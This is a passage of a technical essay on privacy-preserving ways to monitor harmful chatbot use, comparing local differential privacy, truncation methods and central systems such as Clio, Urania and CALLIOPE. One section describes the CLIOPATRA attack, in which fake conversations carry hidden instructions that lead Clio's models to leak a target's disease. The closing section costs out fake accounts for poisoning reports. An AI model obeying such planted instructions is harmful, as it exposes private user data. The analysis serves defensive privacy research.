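Subtracting the variance removes what noise adds to the squared difference on average. The server then calculates the expected squared error of a new estimate from the users available in the other half. If *dis* is larger than this error, the server collects and publishes the new estimate. Otherwise it repeats the old figure and saves that week's users for later. No user reports more than once in any *w* consecutive weeks, so the method satisfies w-event privacy.

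With *w* = 52 and four weeks of saved users, a week of the burst has an 82% chance of triggering a new estimate, assuming the last published figure was accurate. The new estimate comes from 3.8 million users, and the overall chance of an alarm that week is about 73%, compared with 50% when each user reports in one random week. But the new estimate uses four weeks' worth of users, so the server must repeat it for three more weeks, and the dashboard would show a four-week burst when the real one lasted two.

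The rule works much less well for smaller changes. A rise from 0.10% to 0.15% triggers a new estimate in 32% of weeks, but noise in the test triggers one in 26% of weeks even when nothing has changed. The server would therefore usually miss a 50% rise and often use its saved users on a false trigger.

With several categories, the rule can miss the burst entirely. It averages the squared changes over all categories, so a change in one rare harm has little effect on the average. Suppose the developer tracks nine categories with optimized unary encoding and has saved four weeks of users. The burst raises the share of one harm and lowers the share of "no harm", leaving the other seven unchanged, so the average squared change is 8.9 × 10⁻⁷. The expected squared error of a new estimate is about 9.6 × 10⁻⁷, so the server would repeat the old figures even if its test had no noise. The developer could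 test each category separately, but noise would then trigger at least one of the nine tests in about 93% of quiet weeks, leaving few users to save.

The experiments in *LDP-IDS* support both the method and this concern. Population division had much smaller errors than budget division on simulated and real data, and saving users for times of change usually improved the estimates further. The simulated yes-or-no streams began with shares between 5% and 12.5%, at least 50 times the usual share in the weekly example. The experiments also tested a simple method in which all users report at once with the full budget and the server repeats the resulting estimate for the rest of the window. This method often had the smallest average error, but on most datasets it was the worst at detecting when the true figure rose above a set level, because it was usually repeating an old estimate. A developer that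 picks a method by its average error could therefore pick the one most likely to miss a burst.

Repeated figures also distort a cumulative-sum alarm, which treats each week's estimate as new evidence. If the published figure is 50,000 users too high and the server repeats it for six weeks, the alarm adds the same error to its score six times. The developer should update the score only when a fresh estimate arrives, and the dashboard should mark repeated figures.

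## Truncating large values and heavy users

A yes-or-no label treats a user with one flagged prompt the same as a user with 500. To measure the amount of harmful use, a developer could instead have each device report a number, such as how many of its user's prompts a classifier flagged that day. Numbers need more noise than labels, because the noise has to hide the largest number that anyone might report.

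### The trade between noise and bias

The standard way to randomize a number is to add Laplace noise, a random amount that is usually near zero and is as likely to be negative as positive. If every true number lies between 0 and a limit θ, two users can differ by as much as θ, and the noise satisfies ε-LDP if its standard deviation is √2·θ/ε. When *n* users report, the total has a standard error of

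$$\frac{\theta\sqrt{2n}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With a million users, ε = 1 and a limit of 500 prompts per user, the standard error of the estimated total is about 707,000 prompts. Every device has to add noise scaled to the 500-prompt limit, even if its user sent nothing, because a less noisy report would reveal that the user sent few prompts.

A limit that no user could exceed may be far too high. *Almost Instance-optimal Clipping for Summation Problems in the Shuffle Model* (2024) gives the example of numbers stored in 32 bits, which can exceed four billion. Noise on that scale could be much larger than the true total. Truncation sets a lower limit and replaces every value above it with that limit. This reduces the noise but biases the total downward, because part of the heaviest users' activity is not counted.

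Suppose 200,000 of a million users each ask a chatbot three medical questions a week, and another 100 users ask 500 each. The true total is 650,000. The table shows what the collector gets at ε = 1.

| Limit θ | Average estimate | Lost to truncation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 650,000 | 0 | 707,000 |
| 50 | 605,000 | 45,000 | 70,700 |
| 3 | 600,300 | 49,700 | 4,240 |
| 1 | 200,100 | 449,900 | 1,410 |

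The estimate is too noisy to be useful without truncation. Truncating values at three makes it precise, though about 8% too low on average. Truncation helps in cases like this, where most of the total comes from many people with small numbers and a few outliers would otherwise determine how much noise is added to everyone's reports.

The best limit depends on how many users exceed it. Raising the limit by one prompt adds about 1,414 to the standard error but recovers one prompt from each user above the limit, so it reduces the combined error only if more than about 1,414 users exceed the limit. In the example, 200,100 users exceed a limit of two, but only 100 exceed a limit of three.

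Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, derived the corresponding rule for central differential privacy, where the noise does not grow with the number of users. The best limit in that setting is roughly the (1/ε)-th largest value. At ε = 1 that is the largest value, so nothing needs truncating, and at ε = 0.01 it is the hundredth largest. They tested the rule on 20 million movie ratings from 138,000 people. Truncating at the median, a common rule of thumb, or at the 95th percentile worked well for at most one value of ε and poorly for others.

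Huang, Liang and Yi (2021), in *Instance-optimal Mean Estimation Under Differential Privacy*, extended this kind of rule to the local model. They used Gaussian noise, for which the best limit at a comparable level of privacy is the value that about 2,000 of a million users exceed. A group of 100 heavy users is therefore above the best limit however many prompts they send. NIST's *Summation and Average Queries*, a guide from the US standards institute, recommends the lowest limit that changes very few data points. That works well for estimating what people spend on coffee, but in harm monitoring those few data points may come from the people the developer is looking for.

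The collector can remove much of the bias afterwards if users' counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random events, as *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) shows. *Private Statistical Estimation via Truncation* (Zampetakis and Zhou, 2025) does something similar for a wider family of distributions, provided that a reasonable share of the data lies within the limits. Both methods are for central differential privacy, and they infer the missing tail from the shape of the rest of the data. The collector can learn little about 100 people who are running a scam from the habits of 999,900 ordinary users. Without such assumptions about the distribution, some trade-off is unavoidable. *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* (2023) proves that no private estimate of an average can combine low bias,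 low error and strong privacy for every distribution with a bounded variance.

### How ToPL chooses a limit

To choose a limit, the collector needs to know roughly how the values are distributed, and under LDP it has to learn this from noisy reports too. In *Continuous Release of Data Streams under both Centralized and Local Differential Privacy*, Wang and colleagues describe a method called ToPL that uses the first part of a stream to find the limit and the rest to estimate totals.

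The early users report through the Square Wave mechanism, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Numerical Distributions under Local Differential Privacy*, designed for numbers. Generalized randomized response treats all wrong answers alike, but a report of 90 still carries information if the truth is 100. The device first divides its number by the largest allowed value, so that it lies between 0 and 1. It then reports a random number between −*b* and 1 + *b*, and any number within *b* of the truth is *e*^ε times as likely as any number farther away. The width is

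$$b = \frac{\varepsilon e^{\varepsilon} - e^{\varepsilon} + 1}{2e^{\varepsilon}(e^{\varepsilon} - 1 - \varepsilon)},$$

which is about 0.26 at ε = 1. If the largest allowed value is 500 and a user has 100 flagged prompts, the report falls between −28 and 228 with probability 58%, and otherwise anywhere else between −128 and 628.

The collector then uses expectation maximization to look for the distribution of true values that best explains all the reports. It starts with a guess, divides each report among the true values that could have produced it, in proportion to that guess, adds up the shares to get a better guess, and repeats. If the procedure runs too long, it starts fitting the noise, so Li and colleagues average each estimate with its neighbours after every round.

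Wang and colleagues expected most values to be small, so they made two changes. They dropped the averaging, which sometimes pushed the estimate towards both ends of the range. They also added a pruning step, in which the collector goes up the list of possible values until it finds five in a row with estimated shares below 0.1%, then sets the shares of all values beyond that point to zero.

Next, the collector calculates the expected error for each possible limit and picks the limit with the smallest. The formula assumes that analysts will ask for totals over random stretches of the stream, up to *r* values long:

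$$\frac{r}{3}\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde v) + \frac{r^2}{24}\Big(\sum_{t>\theta}\tilde f_t\,(t-\theta)\Big)^2.$$

Here Var(*ṽ*) is the variance of one noisy report, which grows with θ², and *f̃_t* is the estimated share of users with value *t*. The sum is the average amount truncation removes from each value. The paper's factor of *r*²/24 seems to be a mistake, because the average squared length of such a stretch is about *r*²/6. The formula therefore weights the squared bias at a quarter of what it should, which makes the chosen limit too low.

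The server sends θ to the remaining users, whose devices truncate their own values and report them through the Hybrid mechanism. *Collecting and Analyzing Multidimensional Data with Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced this mechanism. Its reports are unbiased, so the collector can simply add them up. The device rescales its value to between −1 and 1 and randomly picks one of two methods. The first, by Duchi and colleagues, always reports one of two extreme numbers, with the same probabilities as Microsoft's one-bit reports. The second, the Piecewise mechanism, reports a number from a continuous range and is more likely to pick from a region that moves with the true value. The two-number method is noisiest for values in the middle of the range and the Piecewise mechanism for values at the ends, so mixing them evens out the noise. At ε = 1, the device uses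 the Piecewise mechanism 39% of the time. The variance is then 4.3 for every true value, compared with up to 4.7 for the two-number method alone, up to 5.2 for the Piecewise mechanism alone and 8 for Laplace noise. When ε is 0.61 or less, the device always uses the two-number method.

### What the tests of ToPL measured

Wang and colleagues tested ToPL on four datasets: counts of internet address lookups on a campus, New York taxi fares, clicks on a Hungarian website, and the sizes of shop transactions. Each dataset had between 516,000 and 8.7 million values, with a long tail. In the Hungarian website data, for example, values could reach 41,270, but the largest was 2,498 and 99.5% were at most 133.

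The researchers used the first 65,536 values to choose the limit. They varied ε for this step from 0.2 to 2 and kept it at 1 for the later reports. Accuracy hardly changed, because the chosen limit was stable. The experiment does not show how accurate the totals would be if every report used ε = 0.2. The two changes to the Square Wave procedure reduced the mean squared error of the totals by a factor of about 100 on all four datasets.

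The abstract also mentions an improvement of "6-10 orders of magnitude", but that figure compares ToPS, the central version of the method, with an earlier central method. The earlier method was a weak competitor. In the experiments on choosing a limit, it picked limits so high that its totals were always less accurate than an estimate of zero.

ToPL guarantees only event-level privacy, so daily counts would still reveal a habit that lasts for months. A developer could get user-level protection by letting each user report only once, either to help set the limit or to add to the total.

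ToPL also assumes that the distribution stays the same after the collector sets the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and some users who used to send 10 flagged prompts a day start sending 500. Their values are still truncated to 10, so the expected total does not change. *N-output Mechanism* (2025) estimates the distribution by applying expectation maximization to reports from several methods designed for averages. Doing this with the later reports would not reveal the increase, because the values are already truncated at 10. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the limit again from time to time, which requires either more of the privacy budget or a new group of users.

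### A hundred people with 500 flagged prompts each

Suppose harmful use is concentrated, so that 100 of a million users each send 500 flagged prompts and the rest send none. The collector adds up the users' reports, each of which already includes Laplace noise at ε = 1.

| Limit θ | Prompts left after truncation | Standard error | Signal in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50,000 | 707,000 | 0.07 |
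| 50 | 5,000 | 70,700 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 14,100 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,410 | 0.07 |

Truncation shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor. If *k* heavy users all reach the limit, the signal is *k*θ and the standard error is θ√(2*n*)/ε, so their ratio, *k*ε/√(2*n*), does not depend on θ. The 50,000 prompts are no easier to detect than 100 would be if each of these people had sent only one. Under central differential privacy, with a limit of 500, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 707 prompts, so the signal would be 71 standard errors.

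A better randomizer makes little difference. The Hybrid mechanism raises the signal from 0.07 to 0.097 standard errors. The two-number method on its own does slightly better, at 0.104, because it is least noisy at the ends of the range and almost everyone in this example is at zero. The Hybrid mechanism limits noise in the worst case, which seldom occurs in data about rare harm.

Even if the collector knew the distribution exactly, it could not choose a useful limit. With the Hybrid mechanism, a limit of about five minimizes the squared error of the total, but the typical error is still about 49,800 prompts. Ignoring the reports and always estimating zero would give an error of 50,000.

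ToPL's pruning step would also remove these users from the estimated distribution, since they make up 0.01% of the population and the step's cutoff is 0.1%. The collector would then choose a limit as if they did not exist. However, the main reason for missing them is noise. Only about seven of them would be among the first 65,536 users, and even a yes-or-no question to that many people at ε = 1 gives a count with a standard error of 246 users.

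Pruning does more damage to a larger group whose counts are far above everyone else's. Suppose 10,000 users, or 1%, send 500 flagged prompts each, while everyone else sends at most three. If the estimated distribution correctly shows almost nobody between three and 500, the collector finds five small shares in a row just above three and deletes the group at 500. It would then choose a limit of about three, although the best limit is about 495. The group's contribution to the total would fall from 5 million prompts to 30,000. The collector could still detect a signal, at almost ten standard errors, but would underestimate the amount by a factor of more than 150. A developer that uses ToPL for harm monitoring should leave out the pruning or check separately for a distant group.

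### Limiting how many reports each user sends

A developer can also limit the influence of heavy users by having each device report on individual prompts, up to a maximum number per week. Each report indicates whether a randomly chosen prompt was flagged, and the device divides the user's privacy budget among the reports. Every device must send the same number of reports, adding empty ones if necessary, so that the number doesn't reveal how much someone uses the AI.

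A maximum of one report per device is best for finding the 100 heavy users. If all of their prompts are flagged and each device sends one report at ε = 1, the signal is 0.10 standard errors. With ten reports at ε = 0.1 each, it falls to 0.03, because the heavy users contribute ten times as many true yeses but the noise in the total grows by a factor of more than 30.

When each user has several counts, such as one for each kind of harm, Wang, Xiao and colleagues likewise find that at any ε below 5, each device should report only one count, chosen at random, and use its whole privacy budget on it.

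Event-level privacy makes the flagged prompts much easier to detect, but it protects heavy users poorly. Suppose every prompt gets its own report at ε = 1, and ordinary users send 20 prompts each. The collector receives about 20 million reports, and the 50,000 flagged prompts stand out by about 12 standard errors. Each heavy user sends 500 reports, with a combined privacy budget of ε = 500. About 366 of those reports are yeses, compared with about 134 for someone with 500 harmless prompts. If the collector can tell which reports came from the same account, it can identify all 100 heavy users.

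### Asking whether a user passed a threshold

A simpler design is to ask a yes-or-no question with a threshold, such as "did this user send at least ten flagged prompts this week?" The device counts the prompts and randomizes only the answer. At ε = 1, the 100 heavy users produce a signal of 0.10 standard errors, the same as with the two-number method. The results match because the two-number method is equivalent to asking each user whether their count exceeds a random threshold between zero and θ, and then randomizing the answer.

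A fixed threshold lets the developer choose whom to count. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless prompt in a thousand and its errors are independent, a user who sends 200 harmless prompts a week has an 18% chance of at least one false flag that week, but almost no chance of ten. A threshold of ten therefore removes most of the false flags that would otherwise outnumber real cases of a rare harm. It works less well for someone writing a crime novel, whose prompts may trigger the same error repeatedly.

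A threshold also separates a few heavy users from many light ones. If the total rises by 100,000 flagged prompts, the increase could come from 200 people who sent 500 each or from 100,000 people who sent one each. With a threshold of ten flagged prompts per person, only the 200 people would be counted.

The threshold does not make the group of 100 detectable. As with any yes-or-no label, detecting a share of 0.01% at ε = 1 takes about a billion users. With a million users, the developer would have to raise ε to about 7, and about one in ten people who reported a "yes" would then be a heavy user.

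A yes-or-no report also cannot distinguish a user with ten flagged prompts from a user with 500. If severity matters, the developer can divide devices at random into three groups and ask each group about a different threshold, such as five, 50 and 500. Among 100 million users at ε = 1, this raises the smallest detectable share at each threshold from 0.032% to about 0.055%, but the developer can then see whether a rise comes from more people with a few flagged prompts or more people with hundreds, which a truncated total would not show.

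## Finding harms that nobody has listed

The methods so far all start from a list of harms. A new kind of misuse is not on the list, so the classifier labels it as "no harm" or as whichever listed harm it resembles. Collecting more reports doesn't help, because none of them has a label for the new misuse.

Suppose teenagers start playing a dangerous game they call "skydrop" and ask a chatbot for tips. The developer could have each device report the unfamiliar words in its user's prompts, but it couldn't use unary encoding, which needs one bit for every possible word. With a set of 100 characters, each report would need 100 trillion bits just to cover the possible seven-character strings.

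### Building words from common beginnings

Google had this problem with Gboard, its phone keyboard, which needs to learn new words that many people type. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that builds the words one character at a time, using the fact that a common word must also have a common beginning.

In each round, the server sends a new group of devices a list of common word beginnings. If a device's user has typed an unfamiliar word that starts with one of them, the device reports that beginning plus the word's next character. For example, if "sky" is on the list, a device with "skydrop" reports "skyd". A device with no match reports "none". Each device randomizes its report before sending it, using Subset Selection, which hides the true category in a random set of others. The server keeps the 10,000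 beginnings with the most support and sends them to the next group. After 15 rounds, it has a list of whole words.

This method finds only common words, because each round uses only a fraction of the users and tests a million candidates (10,000 beginnings times 100 characters). With so many candidates, noise is likely to make some unused strings look popular. Suppose 100 million users each have one unfamiliar word and are divided among 15 rounds. To let through only about one false string per round, the server has to set its threshold at 4.75 standard errors instead of the 1.645 that suits a single yes-or-no question. At ε = 1, about 475,000 people would have to use "skydrop" for it to pass a round 95% of the time. If the developer already knew the word and asked about it directly, 31,600 would be enough. At ε = 10, the method needs only about 3,500 people.

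Google chose ε = 10. Sun and colleagues first tested the method on words that Gboard already knew but people seldom typed. The words it found accounted for 77% to 92% of all uses of words on the test list. The best result came from running the method twice, with the second run ignoring words found in the first. They then searched for new words among 15 million users of US English over 60 days. The words they found accounted for 16.8% of the unfamiliar words people typed. They calculated that a word occurring fewer than 45 times has at most a 5% chance of appearing in the results, and that a word has to be considerably more common to be found reliably.

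The discovered words included "dragonborn", "afternoonish", "srry" and the Spanish word "tiene". A chatbot developer would get a similar list, with a word like "skydrop" among thousands of harmless ones. The method would work best for a jailbreak prompt (text meant to get a model to ignore its rules) that people copy word for word, and poorly for a shared delusion that everyone describes differently. A model on the device could first turn each conversation into a keyword, but models on different devices would then have to produce the same keyword for something that has no name yet.

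### What Gboard gained by dropping local noise

Google has since replaced this method. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) report in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* that the LDP version took weeks to run and often failed to find new words in languages with few users, and Gboard supports more than 900 languages. They also call the LDP version's local guarantee weak because it allows ε = 10 per device per day, which adds up to 70 in a week.

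With the replacement, Google found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, at ε = ln 3 (about 1.1) per device per week, the same ε as a single answer through the 0.75 spinner. Van Overveldt and Ramage give no Indonesian figure for the older method, so the gain in words is unknown, but the replacement is much faster and more private.

The new guarantee is central differential privacy. Devices encrypt their words before uploading them. Only an approved program running in a trusted execution environment can decrypt the words, and outsiders can check the program's code. The program limits how many words each device contributes, counts them, adds noise to the counts and publishes only the words whose noisy count exceeds a threshold.

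Noise alone wouldn't be enough here. If only one person has ever typed a certain string, publishing the string reveals that somebody typed it, however noisy the count beside it. The threshold keeps such strings out, except with a very small probability δ. Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *CALLIOPE*, use a threshold of this kind for keywords from conversations. If each conversation contributes at most *c* keywords, the threshold is

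$$\tau = c\left(1 + \frac{\ln(c/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

rounded up. With one keyword per conversation, ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, τ is 15. With five keywords it is 83, and with five keywords at ε = 0.1 it is 777. The number of users does not appear in the formula, so 100 people with the same new word would stand out as clearly among a billion users as among a million. Under LDP, the required number grows with the square root of the number of users.

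### Letting devices vote on invented examples

In April 2025, Apple described another way to use noisy reports to study how people use Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. One feature, Genmoji, creates an emoji from a typed description. Apple polls devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics to find out whether a particular fragment has appeared in a prompt. A device may send a true answer or a random one, and Apple sets the amount of noise so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it.

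For longer texts such as emails, Apple writes synthetic messages on many topics and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each participating device compares these embeddings with a few of its user's recent emails and reports, with noise, which synthetic message is closest. Apple learns which synthetic messages are chosen most often but never receives the emails.

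A chatbot developer could do the same with thousands of invented examples of misuse. Matching by meaning would group people who describe the same thing in different words, which the prefix method cannot do. But a person or a model would first have to invent an example close to the new harm. If nobody had thought of "skydrop", devices might match it to an example about dares or parachuting, and the developer would see matches to that example rise without knowing why.

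### Clio reads the conversations

A system that reads the conversations centrally doesn't need to guess which harms to look for. The best documented is Anthropic's Clio, in which one model summarizes each conversation and another describes groups of similar ones. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives the details that matter for rare harms. Software groups the summaries by their embeddings and removes groups with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations. The model that writes the descriptions sees only a random sample from each remaining group, along with contrasting examples from other groups. A third model then rates how well each description protects privacy, from 1 to 5, and descriptions rated 3 or higher pass.

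Besides finding the spam network mentioned earlier, Anthropic has used Clio to watch for new risks around elections and product launches and to check its classifiers. In Clio's groups, it found harmful translation requests that the classifiers had missed and harmless questions about Dungeons & Dragons that they had flagged.

With a minimum group size of 50, Clio can find a harm that is thousands of times rarer than anything LDP could discover at ε = 1. But 50 similar conversations do not always form their own group. If Clio groups them with 2,000 harmless conversations about extreme sports, a sample of 50 from that group will contain only one or two of them, and the model that writes the description from that sample may not mention them.

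### Filling a group with fake conversations

The minimum size is supposed to ensure that each description covers many people. Annamalai and colleagues showed that an attacker can supply all but one of them. Their attacker knows a certain person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn what disease that person has discussed with a chatbot.

If the minimum is 50, the attacker submits 49 fake conversations that mention the same age, gender and symptom as the real one, so that the software is likely to group them together. Each fake also contains hidden instructions for Clio's first model to copy the text unchanged, and for the model that writes the description to include the disease from the real conversation. If the real conversation joins the fakes, the group reaches 50 and Clio publishes its description. Otherwise the group stays at 49 and Clio removes it, so the attacker can use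 the minimum, which is meant to protect the person, to learn whether the attack has worked.

Annamalai and colleagues built their own copy of Clio with four families of models and attacked it, using 1,000 real chats and 100 synthetic medical conversations as targets. Without seeing Clio's output, a language model could guess the disease from the known details 22% of the time. The last two columns of the table are for a cautious attacker who answers only when a published description names a disease.

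| Models used in Clio | Fakes grouped with the target | Disease found by the best attack | Cautious attacker answers | Those answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 46% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The attack gets harder as the number of conversations grows, because the target is more likely to end up in another group. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version got an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. All of those answers were right. The researchers did not test the attack on millions of conversations, which Clio may analyze at once.

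Raising the minimum would hide more real harms without reliably stopping the attack, since the attacker can submit more fakes. With 1,000 fakes among 100,000 chats, the Claude version still grouped fakes with the target's chat for 9% of targets. Checking the output doesn't reliably help either. In a stealthier version of the attack, the description appeared to be about a request for a paper on Covid-19 and a disease that the target had.

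Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack would be but acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it let outside researchers run studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and published the resulting descriptions. Third-party auditors could not reidentify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors did not consider an attacker who both knows about a study and adds conversations to it, which outside researchers or their acquaintances could now do.

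### Urania publishes only what common keywords convey

Differential privacy holds whatever the other conversations in the data are, even if some are fake. *Urania*, Google's system for the same task, applies it at every step where information leaves the private data. A private grouping algorithm finds the centers of the groups. The system then adds noise to each group's size and skips any group whose noisy size is too small. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the description from the most frequent keywords without seeing any conversation, so hidden instructions in a fake conversation never reach that model.

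The privacy budgets of these steps add up. The table shows how many of the topics in a non-private version's descriptions were also captured by Urania, in tests on a public collection of chatbot conversations. The total privacy budgets include ε = 1 for the group sizes and ε = 1 for choosing the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topics captured |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
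| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to 300 at ε = 5. Between ε = 17 and ε = 14, the number of groups fell by only 11%, while topic coverage fell by 36%. The researchers suspect that the grouping algorithm systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but their tests could not identify which. This is a serious problem for finding new harms, because the developer would not know what kind of misuse it was missing.

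The settings with good coverage also have weak formal guarantees. At ε = 14, the presence of one conversation can make a given output more than a million times as likely. Urania may leak much less in practice. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) reports a test in which an attacker tried to tell whether a particular conversation was in the data. The attack was weak against both versions, scoring 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private version, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

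Knop and Liu also emphasize that language models acting as judges preferred the private descriptions up to 70% of the time. But when a model scored each description separately from 1 to 5, both kinds averaged below 1.4, so both were poor. The keyword list also makes new harms harder to find. To get on the list, "Skydrop" would have to be common enough to pass a threshold and then be among the 200 words that a model keeps. Otherwise, Urania might describe the group with words such as "game", "height" and "challenge", which could also describe an ordinary sport.

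### What Google's study of image generation left out

Tucker-Ray and colleagues used Urania to sort the conversations in their study of Gemini's image features into about 800 groups. Some of these groups, such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores", are ones few people would have listed in advance.

But the study was not designed to find misuse. The researchers first sorted the conversations into five broad categories and removed those that were unclear or didn't fit. In the recreation category, they kept only groups that matched trends they already knew from the press, social media and blog posts. They also excluded groups with fewer than 50 conversations. Any of these steps could have removed a new form of abuse.

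The minimum of 50 applied to a sample. If a developer analyzes a random 1% of its conversations, there must be about 5,000 real cases of a harm for the sample to contain 50 on average. Random sampling helps keep ε low because most conversations never enter the analysis, but a harm must then occur more often before anyone can see it.

Urania also processed only the text of the prompts. Tucker-Ray and colleagues warn that the study may have missed some uses entirely, and give the example of a user who uploads two pictures and writes "make this look like this". Someone making a degrading picture of a classmate could write the same prompt.

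### When a model fills in the missing topics

Google's newer systems are designed to keep more topics at a small ε. CALLIOPE, by Cohen and colleagues, drops the embeddings. A model extracts keywords from each conversation, and the system keeps those above the threshold described earlier. Another model uses these keywords to propose a list of topics, and a model then assigns each conversation to one of them. The process repeats within each topic to find subtopics. In the researchers' tests, a judge who saw a few conversations from one group could pick out that group's description more often with CALLIOPE than with Urania. On a collection of over a million short requests, CALLIOPE cost about $175 to run, compared with about $40 for Urania.

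When ε is very small, the threshold may remove every keyword, and the model then proposes topics from its own knowledge. The list still looks sensible, but it contains topics the model would expect people to discuss with a chatbot, so it cannot include a harm that appeared after the model's training. Cohen and colleagues also note that CALLIOPE works on fixed batches. A harm monitor would have to update its topics every week as conversations arrive and distinguish new trends from noise without using up the privacy budget, which remains an open problem.

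Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, combine the two sources of topics deliberately. Their system searches the data for categories and then asks a model to add plausible ones that the search may have missed. The search keeps a category if its noisy count exceeds

$$\tau = 1 + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. With σ = 10 and δ = one in a million, τ is about 49 conversations. If the developer studies five attributes at three levels of detail with the same total budget, σ grows by a factor of almost four and τ rises to about 200.

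SHIP turns the conversations into a synthetic table that analysts can use to answer questions. At ε = 1 on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, a model answered 63% of factual questions correctly from SHIP's table and 6% from Urania's descriptions. Chen and colleagues point out that they designed SHIP for this task, whereas Urania is meant for open-ended browsing. The analysts' questions also determined which attributes SHIP extracted. SHIP was no more accurate with a larger privacy budget, scoring 53% at ε = 5 and 59% at ε = 10. This suggests that much of its accuracy came from the categories the model proposed, which are useful for familiar subjects but not for unfamiliar ones.

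The researchers also used SHIP to find the order in which topics came up in a conversation. It recovered short sequences but missed long ones, even at ε = 10, because each long sequence was rare even if its individual topics were common. For the same reason, it would miss a harm that consists of an unusual sequence of ordinary requests.

### Measuring a harm after someone has named it

Groups that software finds in the data can change from one run to the next. If Urania produces a group called "Dangerous Outdoor Challenges" in March and one called "Teen Stunts and Dares" in April, the developer can't simply subtract one count from the other. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) introduced DP-SPIN, which avoids this problem by using public or separate data to fix the concepts beforehand.

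DP-SPIN gives each text a total weight of at most 1 and divides it among up to three concepts. It sums each concept's weights across texts, adds noise and reports the concepts with the largest totals. A model writes a summary from this list, and a program checks that the list supports every claim in the summary. Unlike Urania and CALLIOPE, DP-SPIN can also protect everything a user has written, by limiting each user's total weight.

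DP-SPIN cannot discover a concept. It also has no fixed minimum group size, because it reports only the largest concepts. In the main tests, on consumer complaints and on product and restaurant reviews, the system chose ten concepts from lists of 46 to 200. Razeghi inserted varying numbers of artificial records about an extra concept, which seldom appeared in the results when there were few such records. A rare harm would almost never be among the ten largest concepts. A developer could instead publish noisy totals for every concept on a short list of harms, and add "skydrop" to the list once someone had noticed it.

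### How soon a growing harm becomes visible

A new harm usually starts small, so a minimum group size determines how long it can grow unseen. Suppose one person on a service with 100 million users asks about "skydrop" in the first week, and the number of people asking doubles every week. Assume that each of them has one conversation about it a week, that the developer analyzes each week's conversations separately with a new privacy budget, and that the software correctly recognizes what the conversations have in common.

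| Method | Approximate number of cases needed | First week with enough cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clio with a minimum of 50 | 50 | 7 |
| CALLIOPE's keyword threshold at ε = 1, five keywords per conversation | 95 | 8 |
| Prefix method under LDP at ε = 10 | 3,500 | 13 |
| Minimum of 50 in a 1% sample | 5,000 | 14 |
| Prefix method under LDP at ε = 1 | 475,000 | 20 |

The figure for CALLIOPE is slightly above its threshold of 83, so that noise seldom hides the keyword. The figures for the prefix method assume that everyone uses the same word and that all 15 rounds fit in a week.

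Many serious harms never keep doubling for seven weeks. Anthropic's most urgent child safety reports, for example, averaged about seven a week in the first half of 2026. If all of them had involved the same new method, a system with a minimum of 50 would have taken about seven weeks to show it. But the reports covered several crimes, so some kinds might not have reached 50 in the whole half-year.

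A safety team could use a lower minimum group size for conversations that a general classifier rates as concerning, even if the classifier cannot identify the harm. Clio already gives conversations such a score. But a group of 12 concerning conversations could come from 12 people planning the same crime or 12 victims describing the same abuser, and a description specific enough to reveal the crime could also identify the victims.

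## Guarding against false reports and broken privacy promises

The calculations so far assume that every device runs the randomizer correctly and sends the result. But users control their own devices. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime could modify the app to always send "no". Someone who wants to embarrass the developer or distract its safety team could open thousands of accounts that always send "yes". The collector cannot dismiss any of these reports as false, because honest devices also send both answers.

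### How much one false report counts

The collector's corrected count is (*Y* − *n*(1 − *p*))/(2*p* − 1), as before. An extra account that always sends "yes" raises both the number of yeses, *Y*, and the number of reports, *n*, by one, so it raises the estimate by

$$\frac{1-(1-p)}{2p-1} = \frac{p}{2p-1} = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

A false "yes" sent without randomization adds 1.58 users to the estimated count at ε = 1 and 10.5 at ε = 0.1. An honest affected user adds only one on average, because their device sometimes sends "no". The collector scales up all reports to correct for this randomization, including false ones that skipped it. Stronger privacy (a smaller ε) requires more scaling, which gives each false report more weight.

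If someone adds 20,000 fake accounts that all report yes to a service with 100 million users at ε = 1, the estimate rises by about 31,600 users, or 3.3 standard errors, which is the detection threshold calculated earlier. To the developer, this would look the same as a new harm affecting 31,600 people, and the false yeses would be hard to pick out among about 27 million honest ones. Collecting reports for more weeks would average out the honest noise but not the false reports.

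*Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) quotes underground prices of 3 to 50 cents for a phone-verified Google account. At those prices, 20,000 accounts would cost between $600 and $10,000.

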